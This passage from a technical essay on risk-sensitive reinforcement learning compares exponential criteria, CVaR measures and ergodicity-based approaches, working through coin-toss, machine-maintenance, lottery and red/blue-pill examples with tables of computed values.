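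Q-learning poses a second problem for the sampling explanation. Because a Q-learning agent learns from single steps rather than whole runs, it can in principle estimate the value of a long winning streak without having seen one. Rare runs should affect Monte Carlo methods much more, which fits the finding that the 2025 agents with a separate state for each round shifted only with Monte Carlo updates. The actor-critic agent in the portfolio test also learns from whole episodes.

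Another possible cause is the loss function, the measure of error a network learns to reduce. Both experiments used the smooth L1 loss, which in its usual form grows with the square of the error for errors smaller than 1, but only linearly for larger ones. Minimising squared errors gives an estimate of the mean, while minimising absolute errors gives an estimate of the median.

When the agent has a wealth of 1 and p is near 0.533, the errors in predicting the next round's wealth are below 1, so the network learns the mean. With a wealth of 100, the errors are much larger. At p = 0.52, the risky action leads to 50 or 200, with a mean of 122, but the estimate that minimises the smooth L1 loss is about 51, so the agent prefers the safe 120. For a wealthy agent, the loss function alone would lower the switching point from 0.533 to about 0.5. This would look like an effect of M, because the agent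 gets far from its starting wealth only if rounds repeat. The loss function would not explain a shift all the way to 0.368, and this effect would not arise if the rewards were plain multipliers.

The loss function has a less direct effect in the portfolio test, where it trains only the network that estimates the return. The optimiser may also affect the result there. Verbruggen and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A single enormous win therefore changes the policy much less than it would if updates were proportional to its size, which again favours typical outcomes when M is large.

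The printed Q-learning algorithm also never treats the last round as final, and always adds the discounted value of the wealth the agent has reached. The discount factor is 0.9, but the safe action raises wealth by 20% a round, so the discounted gains grow by 8% a round. If the reward is the change in wealth, the values the network is meant to learn are infinite. The learned policies may then depend more on the details of training than on either criterion.

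### Varying the number of episodes

Compounding within an episode is not enough to produce the shift. The PPO agent that Baumann and colleagues trained on the untransformed coin-toss reward also carried its wealth from toss to toss, yet it learned a losing policy. They attribute this to the enormous wins it encountered in training, which is the reverse of the sampling explanation.

Baumann's undated experiment, in the article on ergodicity mentioned earlier, is the closest to a direct test. He trained PPO on the coin-toss game in two ways, without transforming the reward.

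| Episodes | Tosses per episode | Result in ten test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | Nine ended below the starting wealth |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | The policy won |

Baumann explains that with fewer, longer episodes, the agent is less likely to see an extremely lucky run, and predicts that training on a million or a billion episodes would make the losing policy worse. The number of episodes needed to estimate the expected return at full stake fits this explanation. The first agent needed roughly 13,000 and had close to that many, while the second, with its longer episodes, would have needed more than 10⁴⁰⁰. But he changed the number and length of the episodes together, and the second agent also had ten times as many tosses to learn from, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

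A decisive experiment would keep M fixed and vary only the number of episodes. If rare runs cause the shift, the switching point should return to 0.533 as episodes are added, and sooner for a small M. If repetition teaches the agent to value growth, the switching point should stay near 0.368. The learning rate would have to fall during training, or the agent would have to average many complete episodes before each update. Otherwise its estimates would mostly reflect recent episodes, and adding more would not improve them. At M = 20 and p = 0.45, an agent that averages 1,000 complete runs of each action should choose the risky one. Repeating the test with a squared-error loss would show how much of the shift comes from the loss function.

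### What the method requires

Training over repeated rounds requires no knowledge of the dynamics. It also uses no transformation, so it needs no recorded run from which to learn one. Compared with Sheng and Baumann's window method, it has no weight λ to tune and can handle continuous stakes.

Training over repeated rounds needs a setting where the same choice recurs, with its consequences carried forward, and where the agent can start again thousands of times. A simulated bet meets these conditions easily, but a robot that can break does not. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent must also learn how its states develop over time, which is difficult in complex environments. The designer must also choose M, and if the sampling explanation is even partly right, the number of episodes, the learning rate and the loss function all affect which policy emerges. Baumann observes that episode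 length and number are hard to set in advance for the problems where reinforcement learning is most useful, because nobody can solve those problems analytically.

More data and a better optimiser also affect the three methods differently. With a logarithmic reward, they bring the coin-toss agent closer to the Kelly fraction. With a two-round window score, they bring it closer to whichever stake maximises that score. With repeated rounds and an unchanged reward, they should eventually bring it back to staking everything, which is still the best policy under its objective.

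## Risk-sensitive control with an exponential criterion

A designer can also change how the objective itself weighs good and bad runs. In 1972 Howard and Matheson proposed scoring a policy by

J(θ) = (1/θ) × ln E[exp(θR)],

where R is the return and θ is any number except zero. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace the term "risk-sensitive" to that paper. A negative θ gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, so the agent is risk-averse. A positive θ makes it risk-seeking. (Many authors put a minus sign in front of θ or minimise costs instead, so their positive parameters mean caution.)

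For example, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a certain 50 with a 5% chance of 1,000. Both have a mean of 50, and the certain 50 scores 50 at every θ. The gamble scores 32 at θ = −0.001 and 82 at θ = 0.001. When θ is small,

J(θ) ≈ E[R] + (θ/2) × Var(R),

so the agent trades the mean against the variance. At θ = −0.0001 this gives 47.6 for the gamble, very close to the exact 47.7. At θ = −0.001 it gives 26, which is well below 32, because the exponential also takes account of the higher moments of the return.

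Adding a multiple of the variance to the mean breaks dynamic programming, as Biswas and Borkar (2023) explain in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, because the rest of a plan that was best at the start may not be best later on. The exponential avoids this problem by turning the sum of rewards into a product. Rewards already collected multiply every possible future by the same factor, so they can't affect the next decision, and the agent doesn't need to track their total.

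### The long-run version

For a task without an end, one divides by the number of steps T:

Λ(θ) = lim (1/(θT)) × ln E[exp(θ × sum of the first T rewards)], as T → ∞.

Control theorists call the problem of optimising this quantity ergodic risk-sensitive control. "Ergodic" here means only "long-run average" and does not imply that the criterion equals the time average of a single run. Anugu and Pang (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis*, compare risk-sensitive control with what they call conventional ergodic control, which optimises the expected average cost.

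The two can differ even when the rewards are ergodic. If the operator of the machine from the first section services it whenever it is worn, almost every run averages 7.5 a day. The long-run exponential criterion gives different values, which the table lists for a machine that starts worn.

| θ | Service it whenever it is worn | Never service it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.525 | 4.0 | 4 |
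| −0.3 | 4.9 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Near 0 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 4 |

The difference persists in longer runs. Runs with an average well below 7.5 become exponentially rarer as T grows, but for a negative θ their weight in the expectation grows exponentially. An operator with θ below about −0.525 therefore never services the machine, although servicing gives a higher average in almost every long run. As θ goes to minus infinity, the value of servicing falls to 2.5, the average if the machine wears out after every day of work.

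Rare runs can also make the criterion depend on the starting state, however long the horizon. Suppose θ = 0.1 and the operator never services a machine that starts in good order. Every run eventually averages 4 a day, but the criterion is about 7.8. The chance that the machine is still in good order after T days falls as 0.8ᵀ, or e^(−0.22T), but the weight of such a run relative to the others grows faster, as e^(0.6T). For chains without decisions, Biswas and Borkar quote the exact condition under which the starting state never matters, whatever the rewards. The chain must have a single recurrent class and reach it within some fixed number of steps. The theorem on asymptotically ergodic rewards does not require such a time limit.

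### Solving it as an eigenvalue problem

For a fixed policy, one multiplies each row of the table of transition probabilities by exp(θ × the reward in that state). If every state can be reached from every other, Λ(θ) is the logarithm of the resulting matrix's largest eigenvalue, divided by θ. For the serviced machine, the eigenvalue x solves

x² − 0.8e^(10θ) × x − 0.2e^(5θ) = 0.

At θ = −0.1 the larger root is 0.525, and ln(0.525)/(−0.1) gives the 6.4 in the table.

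To find the best policy, one solves the multiplicative Bellman equation,

e^(θΛ) × ψ(s) = best over actions a of [ e^(θr(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′) ],

where ψ(s) is a positive weight for each state. "Best" means the largest value if θ is positive and the smallest if θ is negative, because dividing by a negative θ reverses the order. Biswas and Borkar report that in a finite process where every policy connects all states, the equation has a solution. It is unique apart from the scale of ψ, and choosing the best action in every state gives an optimal policy.

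The usual algorithm is relative value iteration. It starts from a guess for ψ, computes the right-hand side for every state, and divides all the results by the result for one reference state. The logarithm of that divisor, divided by θ, is the current estimate of Λ. For the machine at θ = −0.1, with good order as the reference state and initial weights of 1, the successive estimates are 10, 8.5, 6.9, 6.3, 6.5 and 6.4. For a worn machine, the algorithm selects running in the first two rounds and servicing from the third on.

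The final weights, 1 for good and 3.14 for worn, also show how pessimistic the criterion is. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a second way to write a risk-averse score, as a worst case over other probabilities. For the exponential criterion with a negative θ,

J(θ) = min over distributions Q of { E_Q[R] + D(Q)/|θ| },

where D(Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the true distribution. It is as though an opponent could alter the odds but had to pay for every departure from the truth. In the machine example with θ = −0.1, the worst alternative is a machine that wears out with probability 0.44 a day instead of 0.2. Its average reward is 5.42, the penalty adds 1.02, and the total is again 6.44. A risk-averse policy thus has some protection against a model that understates the risk of wear. Anugu and Pang use the same idea for continuous-time processes, where the opponent pushes the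 process off course and pays in proportion to the square of the push.

### Two new algorithms

Anugu, Pang and Sassone (2026) published two variants in July in *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*. Both keep a separate estimate of Λ. In each round they update the weights as if the estimate were correct, counting rewards only until the next return to the reference state. If the estimate is correct, the reference state's weight settles at 1. Otherwise the algorithm moves the estimate by a step proportional to the logarithm of that weight. The Jacobi-like version updates all states from the old weights, while the Gauss–Seidel-like version uses each new weight as soon as it is available.

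Anugu and colleagues prove that the errors of both versions shrink by at least a constant factor each round if every policy connects all states, the steps are small enough and the initial guess is not too optimistic. Unlike the older method, neither version requires the chain to be aperiodic.

They tested the algorithms on a queue, where a server chooses how hard to work, and on a network of 20 nodes, where the aim is to leave a region of five nodes as fast as possible. The table gives the number of rounds until successive estimates of Λ differed by less than 0.0001.

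| Test | Older method | Jacobi-like | Gauss–Seidel-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue with 20 places, \|θ\| = 0.05 | 48 | 66 | 45 |
| Queue with 60 places, \|θ\| = 0.001 | 276 | 277 | 738 |
| Network with all nodes linked | 18 | 104 | 88 |
| Network with few links | 319 | 66 | 68 |

No method performs best in every test. The stopping rule may favor the new methods, because their steps shrink over time and small steps make successive estimates similar even when they are still far from the answer. Anugu and colleagues also chose the step sizes for each test by experiment.

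The network test is relevant to irreversible losses because its objective is the rate at which the probability of staying in the region decays. The exponential criterion can express this rate if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of staying. Biswas and Borkar note that one can minimise such an exit rate as well as maximise it. For the delivery robot, the rate of destruction is about 0.01 per trip on the direct route and 0 on the safe one, so a designer who minimised it would get the safe route without choosing a penalty or a discount factor.

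### Discounted policies that change over time

Discounting makes an agent with an exponential criterion less sensitive to risk over time. If γ is the discount factor, all rewards from step t on are multiplied by γᵗ, which has the same effect as replacing θ with θγᵗ. The best action in a given state may therefore depend on t.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, illustrate this with a repeated lottery for a prize of 7. Before each draw, the agent picks one of three options:

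- pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning,
- pay nothing for a 50% chance,
- receive 1 and have a 20% chance.

With θ = −1 and γ = 0.95, the best plan is to take the money and the 20% chance in the first four lotteries, then pay for the 80% chance in all later ones. This plan scores 22.8, compared with 21.4 for paying every time and 15.6 for taking the money every time. An agent that replanned before the fifth lottery, with θ reset to −1, would take the money again and so depart from its original plan.

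Bäuerle and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. They found an older paper's proof of this result hard to verify and partly wrong. In their proof, θγᵗ eventually gets so close to zero that one stationary policy is optimal from then on. If θ itself is close enough to zero, that policy is optimal from the first step. With infinitely many states, the result can fail.

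The range of θ for which one policy suffices depends on the discount factor γ, sometimes discontinuously. In an example with two risky options, the range of negative θ shrinks to nothing as γ approaches ½ from either side, but at exactly ½ it extends to about −3.49. The two options have the same expected return at γ = ½, so even slight risk aversion makes the less variable one better, and it stays better until θ is strongly negative. More generally, a policy that is optimal for all negative θ close enough to zero has the highest expected return and, among policies with that expected return, the lowest variance.

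The policy the agent settles on may not be the best one for the long-run criterion. In the lottery, an agent that maximises Λ at θ = −1 takes the money every time. A discounted agent takes it only at first, but switches later when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99 it takes the money in the first 20 lotteries instead of the first four. Bäuerle and colleagues show that under suitable mixing conditions, the first decision rule of the discounted policy is optimal for the long-run problem once γ is close enough to 1, so the designer should repeat that rule forever and ignore the later ones.

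### From expected wealth to growth

So far R has been a sum of rewards. If the agent's wealth W compounds, one can instead apply the criterion to the logarithm of wealth. Since exp(θ ln W) = W^θ, the score per round becomes

(1/(θT)) × ln E[W^θ].

At θ = 1 this is the growth rate of expected wealth, so it ranks policies as ordinary reinforcement learning does. As θ tends to 0 it becomes the expected change in log wealth per round, which in the coin-toss game is the time-average growth rate. Biswas and Borkar describe the same family in finance, where an investor maximises (1/θ)E[W^θ] for some θ below 1. They show how this becomes a long-run exponential problem when market conditions vary.

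For a constant stake F in the coin-toss game, the rounds are independent, and after dropping the starting wealth the score is

(1/θ) × ln[ ½(1 + 0.5F)^θ + ½(1 − 0.4F)^θ ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives, for θ below 1,

(1 + 0.5F)/(1 − 0.4F) = 1.25^(1/(1 − θ)),

unless the solution is above 1, in which case the agent stakes everything.

| θ | Best stake | Long-run growth per round | Heads probability that the agent acts on |
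|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.062 | +0.27% | 45.8% |
| −1 | 0.125 | +0.47% | 47.2% |
| Near 0 | 0.25 | +0.62% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 55.6% |
| 1 | 1 | −5.1% | 71.4% |

The last column comes from writing the criterion as an optimisation over other probabilities, as with the worn machine. At θ = −1, the agent stakes exactly the Kelly fraction for a coin that lands heads 47.2% of the time. When θ is positive, the minimum becomes a maximum and the penalty is subtracted, so the imagined coin is better than the real one. At θ = 1 it lands heads with probability 5/7, which makes it the same biased coin we used to find how many runs are needed to estimate expected wealth. With that coin, wealth at full stake would grow at a rate of 0.144 a round. Subtracting the penalty of 0.095 leaves 0.049, or ln 1.05, the growth rate of expected wealth.

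An agent that maximises expected wealth is therefore risk-neutral about wealth but risk-seeking about growth. Any θ above 0.5 leads to a losing policy, and for every θ above about 0.76, full stakes maximise the criterion. At θ = 0.5 the agent maximises the expected square root of wealth, which is why the score from a two-round window moved the stake towards 0.5.

For geometric Brownian motion, the criterion equals μ − ησ²/2, the growth rate in Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for waiting, with their risk aversion η equal to 1 − θ.

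### Who chooses θ

The formula contains growth maximisation as a special case but does not determine θ. In risk-sensitive control, θ is a preference, so two designers with the same robot and the same reward may choose different values without either being mistaken. In Peters and Adamou's approach, the dynamics fix the transformation, so the designer does not choose θ.

Baumann and colleagues consider the second account more fundamental because it also applies to machines, which have no psychology. But somebody still chooses the machine's objective. A pension fund that knew the odds of the coin toss perfectly could still prefer a stake of 0.125, which lowers the growth rate by a quarter but makes the swings much smaller. So θ = 0 follows from the dynamics only if we also assume that the fund wants only growth.

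The two approaches also disagree when rewards are additive, because Peters and Adamou's approach implies risk neutrality, while risk-sensitive control still allows any θ.

### The exponential of raw wealth

In 2025 Baumann and colleagues also tried the exponential on the coin-toss game, but applied it to wealth itself rather than its logarithm. Their transformation was h(R) = θ exp(θR), where R is the agent's current wealth. Agents trained with a negative θ consistently learned to stake nothing, while training with a positive θ soon failed because the numbers became too large.

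Staking nothing is close to the right answer for that objective. An agent that minimises E[exp(−αW)], with α = −θ, does best to stake a fixed amount of money,

ln(1.25)/(0.9α) ≈ 0.248/α,

at any level of wealth that can cover it with plenty to spare. If α is 1, it stakes 25 hundredths of one unit out of its 100. If α is 0.01, it stakes about 25, which happens to be the Kelly fraction at the start. But it still stakes about 25 when it has 10,000, so its wealth grows by addition, at an average of 1.24 a round, and not by compounding. The best value of α also depends on the currency, since an agent that counts in cents needs an α a hundred times smaller than one that counts in dollars. Applied to the logarithm of wealth, θ is a pure number.

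The numerical failure is just as easy to reproduce. At θ = 1 the transformed starting wealth is e¹⁰⁰, too large for the 32-bit numbers that most neural networks use. With 64-bit numbers, the transformed wealth exceeds the limit after five heads in a row at full stake. At θ = −1 the rewards are on the order of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent has practically no signal to learn from.

Baumann and colleagues explain both failures by asking when the exponential would be an ergodicity transformation. They assume that h follows Brownian motion with drift and solve for the return, which turns out to be a logarithm of time. They conclude that the exponential suits returns that grow logarithmically, whereas returns in the coin-toss game grow exponentially. They illustrate logarithmic growth with a robot arm that approaches its target quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

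For growing returns, this holds only when θ is positive. Without noise, h changes by a constant amount per step. If θ is positive, the return then has the form (1/θ) ln(c + kt), which rises ever more slowly. If θ is negative, h is always below zero, and a rising h reaches zero after a finite time, when the return becomes infinite. The risk-averse exponential therefore suits returns that grow even faster than exponentially, or returns that fall ever more slowly. The robot arm's return is of the second kind, because its reward is minus the distance to the target and the total can only fall. In the coin-toss game, the risk-averse version failed because it bends the wealth curve in the right direction but too strongly.

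### Learning with an exponential criterion

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate an expected exponential from samples. Several risk-sensitive versions of Q-learning are based on relative value iteration, and Anugu and colleagues suggest that their own algorithms could also be adapted in this way. The exponential transformation is also common in reward-weighted regression, a family of methods that repeat past actions more often the better they turned out. According to Baumann and colleagues, most such work justifies the transformation by intuition.

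Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study a version that avoids policies that change over time. They apply the criterion again at every step instead of once to the whole return:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (1/θ) ln E[exp(θV(s′))] ].

Here θ stays the same at every step, so an optimal stationary policy exists. In the lottery with θ = −1 and γ = 0.95, this agent takes the money every time. Mortensen and Talebi point out that a criterion for the whole return may let the agent pass through dangerous states if the total risk is acceptable. The step-by-step version discourages the agent from entering them at all, which can be too cautious.

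They then ask how many samples a learner needs if a simulator can supply the outcome of any action in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number grows at least as fast as

e^(|θ|/(1 − γ)) / θ²

in the worst case, times the number of state–action pairs and divided by the square of the permitted error. Their own algorithm needs a number that grows with e^(2|θ|/(1 − γ)). Ordinary reinforcement learning has the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ instead.

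| Objective at γ = 0.99 | Factor in the lower bound |
|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 million |
| \|θ\| = 0.1 | 2.2 million |
| \|θ\| = 1 | about 10⁴³ |

The bound is the same for caution and risk-seeking. In both cases, events too rare to appear in the samples can dominate the expected exponential, just as rare runs of heads dominate expected wealth. A mild θ makes the objective only slightly harder to estimate, but a strong θ over a long horizon can make estimation impossible.

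Risk-seeking is useful when only the best of many attempts counts. For example, a language model might write eight solutions to each programming problem, and an automatic test might pick out a correct one. Suppose there are two problems. Policy A always solves the first and never the second, while Policy B solves each in 40% of attempts.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 50% | 40% |
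| Problems solved within eight attempts | 50% | 98% |
| Exponential score at θ = 5, averaged over the problems | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Training on the average success per attempt favours A, although B is far better for a user who can make eight attempts. If the designer computes the exponential score for each problem separately and then averages the two, B wins whenever θ is above 2 ln 1.5, or about 0.81. The reason is that the score of a single problem,

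(1/θ) × ln(1 + p(e^θ − 1)),

rises steeply when the success rate p is near 0 and flattens as p approaches 1. Training therefore gains more from a first success on a hard problem than from greater reliability on an easy one.

The order of the two steps can affect which policy wins. If the designer pools the attempts at both problems before computing the exponential, the score depends only on the overall success rate, and A wins at every θ. For a single problem with a pass-or-fail reward, the exponential never changes which policy is best, because the score always rises with p.

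## Tail-risk measures over an unending run

The exponential criterion counts every outcome and gives the bad ones extra weight. A designer can also score a policy by its worst outcomes alone. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share τ of outcomes. It equals the ordinary mean at τ = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as τ shrinks. Bäuerle and Ott minimised the CVaR of costs.

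For example, the machine from the first section, if its operator services it whenever it is worn, earns −5 on one day in six and 10 on the other five. The worst half of its days consists of all the service days and enough good days to make up the half, so its CVaR at τ = 0.5 is

(1/6 × (−5) + 1/3 × 10) / (1/2) = 5.

For the worst quarter of days the figure is 0, and for the worst tenth it is −5.

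### Judging the whole run or each step

A static measure applies CVaR once, to the total reward of a run. This is easy to interpret, but it can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose a trader maximises the mean of the worst half of her outcomes. With probability 3/4, she will have 100 at the end of the week. Otherwise, something goes wrong on Wednesday and she must choose between a certain 40 and an even chance of 10 or 90.

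| Choice if things go wrong | Score on Monday | Score on Wednesday, once things have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Gamble | 75 | 10 |

On Monday she plans to gamble. The bad case is only a quarter of all outcomes, so it falls entirely within the worst half, and only its mean matters to her. The gamble's mean of 50 is better than 40. On Wednesday only the bad case remains, and the worst half of the gamble is now the 10, so she takes the 40.

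Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem time-consistent if solving it again later, after some uncertainty has been resolved, confirms the original plan. The trader's problem is not time-consistent if she looks only at her present situation. She could keep to her plan by adding Monday's threshold of 100 to her state, as Bäuerle and Ott do.

A nested measure, like Mortensen and Talebi's step-by-step exponential, avoids the reversal. It first scores the trader's position on Wednesday, then applies CVaR to those scores as seen from Monday. Taking the 40 gives a nested score of 70 and gambling gives 55, so she plans on Monday to take the 40 and still takes it on Wednesday.

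Nested scores are harder to interpret because caution accumulates over the steps. In 100 fair coin tosses that each win or lose 1, the worst half of all runs loses about 8 on average. The nested score at τ = 0.5 is −100, because it takes the worst half of the outcomes at each toss, which is always a loss of 1.

Designers accept this for a mathematical reason. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are unsure of the transition probabilities in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. They proved that, among monotone risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return, dynamic programming works only for the worst case, the best case and the mean. They mention nested measures as one way around this limit.

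### Two requirements for an agent that never stops learning

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, ask which risk measures suit continual reinforcement learning, where an agent runs indefinitely and its environment or task may change. They set two requirements:

- Feasibility: the agent must be able to compute its risk assessment from observations over a finite stretch of time, because its memory is finite.
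- Plasticity: new observations, and changes in the agent's own attitude to risk, must keep influencing its assessments and actions. Formally, the flow of information from observations to actions must be above zero infinitely often, with probability one.

They argue that static and nested measures each fail one of the two requirements. A static measure over the first N steps ignores everything after N, which violates plasticity. If N goes to infinity, the agent needs infinite memory.

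The argument about memory is weak because an assessment can depend on the whole past without requiring much memory. For example, an agent can keep a running total or average of all its rewards by storing one or two numbers. An agent with a finite N can also begin a new assessment at every step.

The same reply applies to Rojas and Lee's objection to discounting. They point out that even with a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 6,000 steps after the start has almost no weight. But an agent normally discounts from the present step, so the next reward always has full weight.

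### Does time consistency rule out learning?

One argument against nested measures is that a nested calculation is valid only if the agent stays time-consistent from then on, in which case later observations can't change how risky one prospect is relative to another.

The formal definition of time consistency does not imply this. Acciaio and Penner (2010), in *Dynamic risk measures*, describe risk assessments that change as new information arrives. They call these assessments time consistent if, whenever prospect X will be at least as risky as prospect Y tomorrow in every case, X is also at least as risky as Y today. The definition does not constrain today's ranking when tomorrow's ranking depends on what happens. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the nested recursion.

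Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. Bet A pays 10 on heads and 2 on tails, and bet B pays 1 on heads and 6 on tails. Today A is better, both by its mean (6 against 3.5) and by its worst half (2 against 1). If the coin lands tails, B becomes better. This reversal is time-consistent because neither bet is better in both cases. Rojas and Lee give the standard formal definition of time consistency, but they explain it as a ban on the agent ever changing its mind about relative risk.

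Their argument that nesting prevents learning would also rule out ordinary reinforcement learning, because the mean is a nested measure too. Shen, Obermayer and Stannat (2015) note in *On Average Risk-sensitive Markov Control Processes* that the ordinary expected total can be written as one conditional expectation inside another, step by step.

Nested measures also work in tasks that never end. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, divide the nested score by the number of steps and optimise the long-run result. They prove that a version of Q-learning that repeatedly samples what follows each action converges to the best policy. A second version, for a narrower family of measures, needs no resampling, but they confirmed its convergence only by experiment. Their theory requires a fixed environment and a stronger condition than a single recurrent class.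 If the environment changes in a way the agent's model did not allow for, the agent's earlier assessments will be wrong, as an expected value would be.

### Ergodic risk measures

Rojas and Lee define an ergodic risk measure as a sequence of risk assessments, one for each step, where the agent can closely approximate each assessment from a finite stretch of recent observations. The sequence need not be strictly time-consistent.

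The first property has its intended effect only if the definition sets a fixed upper limit on the length of the stretch. Without one, the agent could always use its whole history, because that history is finite at any given step and the stretch may differ in length from step to step.

The objective they study is more specific. It takes the risk of each single reward, as seen from the start of the policy, and averages it over time:

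lim (1/T) × (ρ[R₁] + ρ[R₂] + … + ρ[R_T]), as T → ∞,

where ρ might be CVaR. If the policy's chain has a single recurrent class, the result doesn't depend on where the agent starts. It is then the CVaR of the long-run distribution of single-step rewards.

Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, had already studied this objective for costs. They had in mind investors who can't tolerate large swings along the way, even if the final result is good. The difficulty is that whether a given reward belongs to the worst share depends on all the other rewards the policy earns, so the Bellman equation fails. Their solution uses another formula for CVaR,

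CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/τ) × E[max(y − R, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold y, the expression in braces is the average of a modified reward, so standard methods can find the best policy for that y. The designer only has to try values of y that are possible rewards, which for the machine are 10, 4 and −5. Xia and Glynn also give a faster method, but it may stop at a policy that is only locally best.

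The table compares the three ways of applying CVaR to the serviced machine. An unserviced machine scores 4 a day in the long run under all three.

| Worst share τ | Single days | Nested, per day | Average of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.75 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | −5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The last column is the limit for long runs, almost all of which average 7.5. The nested operator acts as if the machine wore out with probability 0.2/τ a day, up to a maximum of 1. An operator who looks at the worst 40% of single days stops servicing altogether, because service days are the worst days and the measure therefore counts preventive maintenance as the risk.

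Rojas and Lee also claim that for any bounded measure of the settled reward distribution, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic. Their proof treats the measure as if it assigned a fixed reward to each state and action, which Xia and Glynn show is impossible for CVaR. The conclusion still holds for CVaR, because each fixed threshold gives an ordinary problem, but it is false in general. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 0 and 1 at every step and wants to maximize their variance. Always making the same choice gives a variance of 0, while choosing by coin flip gives ¼.

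### Red pill, blue pill

Rojas and Lee tested the CVaR objective with a learning algorithm from their earlier paper, *Burning RED* (2024). The algorithm is a form of average-reward Q-learning that uses Xia and Glynn's modified reward and adjusts its estimate of the threshold as it learns. It therefore does not have to extend the state or solve a separate problem for each threshold.

At each step the agent takes a red or a blue pill, which puts it in the red or the blue world. Rewards in the red world follow a normal distribution with mean −0.7. In the blue world they come from one of two normal distributions, chosen with equal probability, with means −1.0 and −0.2. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 0.05. The blue world has a higher mean reward (−0.6) but a worse lower tail than the red world.

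In the first experiment, the researchers changed τ from 0.9 to 0.1 after 50,000 steps. The CVaR is higher in the blue world at τ = 0.9 (about −0.65, compared with −0.71 in the red world) but higher in the red world at τ = 0.1 (about −0.79, compared with −1.07 in the blue). Over 50 runs, the agent learned to stay in the blue world and moved to the red one after the change.

In the second experiment, τ stayed at 0.25 and the reward distributions changed twice. Rojas and Lee report that, over 10 runs, the agent found the world with the better CVaR each time. The following values come from the means and standard deviations they chose.

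| Steps | Red: mean | Blue: mean | Red: worst quarter | Blue: worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40,000 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.76 | −1.04 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | −1.50 | −1.13 | −1.56 | −1.29 |
| After 80,000 | −0.50 | −0.70 | −0.56 | −0.94 |

Only the first phase tests whether the agent is cautious. In the other two, the same world is better by both measures, so an agent that maximised its average reward would make the same choices as a cautious one.

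The experiments also can't show an advantage over nested measures. Rewards within each world are independent draws, and for independent rewards the nested score per step equals the CVaR of a single reward. A nested agent would therefore rank the two worlds as the algorithm does in every phase. The results do show that the algorithm can follow a change in the task or in τ, as expected of a learner that keeps exploring and never reduces its step sizes.

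### Compounding wealth and fatal states

Rojas and Lee compare their approach to ergodicity economics, the programme associated with Peters, but the two have little in common beyond the name. Rojas and Lee assume finitely many states, bounded rewards and a Markov chain that settles into a stationary distribution. Under these assumptions, the mean reward across runs already matches the long-run average of a typical run, and their measures add risk aversion.

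The coin-toss game violates the assumptions, and the measure doesn't correct for this. In a late round, the worst share of rewards includes losses from the few runs in which wealth has become enormous. These losses grow with expected wealth, so for any τ below 1 the score falls without limit at every stake above zero, and the agent never plays.

CVaR gives sensible scores when applied to changes in the logarithm of wealth, but the correction for compounding comes from the logarithm, and CVaR only adds caution. The best stake is the Kelly fraction of 0.25 at τ = 1, about 0.13 at τ = 0.95, and zero at τ = 0.9 or below.

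Fatal states cause a different problem, because CVaR per step can rank a policy that leads to one above a safe policy. For learning a policy, Rojas and Lee offer the assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes an absorbing state. Their weaker assumption, a single recurrent class, allows one. If the delivery robot always takes the safe route, it loses 1 point on 19 steps out of 20 and gains 99 on the last, so its CVaR per step is −1 for every τ up to 0.95. A wrecked robot earns 0 per step, so the measure ranks the direct route, which almost surely ends in a wreck, above the safe one. Counting each trip as one step corrects the ranking, because the safe route then scores 80 and the wreck 0.

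### When losses come together

A measure of single-step rewards also ignores their order. Consider two income streams that each pay 2 on 90% of days and lose 8 on the other 10%. In the first, the days are independent of one another. In the second, losses come in crises. A crisis begins with probability 1/90 on any calm day and ends with probability 1/10 on any crisis day, so it lasts ten days on average. The second stream meets all of Rojas and Lee's assumptions.

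| Measure | Independent losses | Losses in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per day | 1 | 1 |
| Worst fifth of single days | −3 | −3 |
| Worst fifth of ten-day totals | −4.2 | −30 |
| Nested CVaR at τ = 0.2, per day | −3 | −8 |
| Long-run exponential criterion at θ = −0.1 | 0.4 | −7.0 |

Every single-day measure, including CVaR and variance, is the same across the streams because their daily distributions are identical. But the difference between the streams matters to an agent that can absorb a loss of only 50, because seven bad days in a row would ruin it. Of the crises, 53% last at least that long. With independent losses, the chance that any given day begins such a run is one in ten million.

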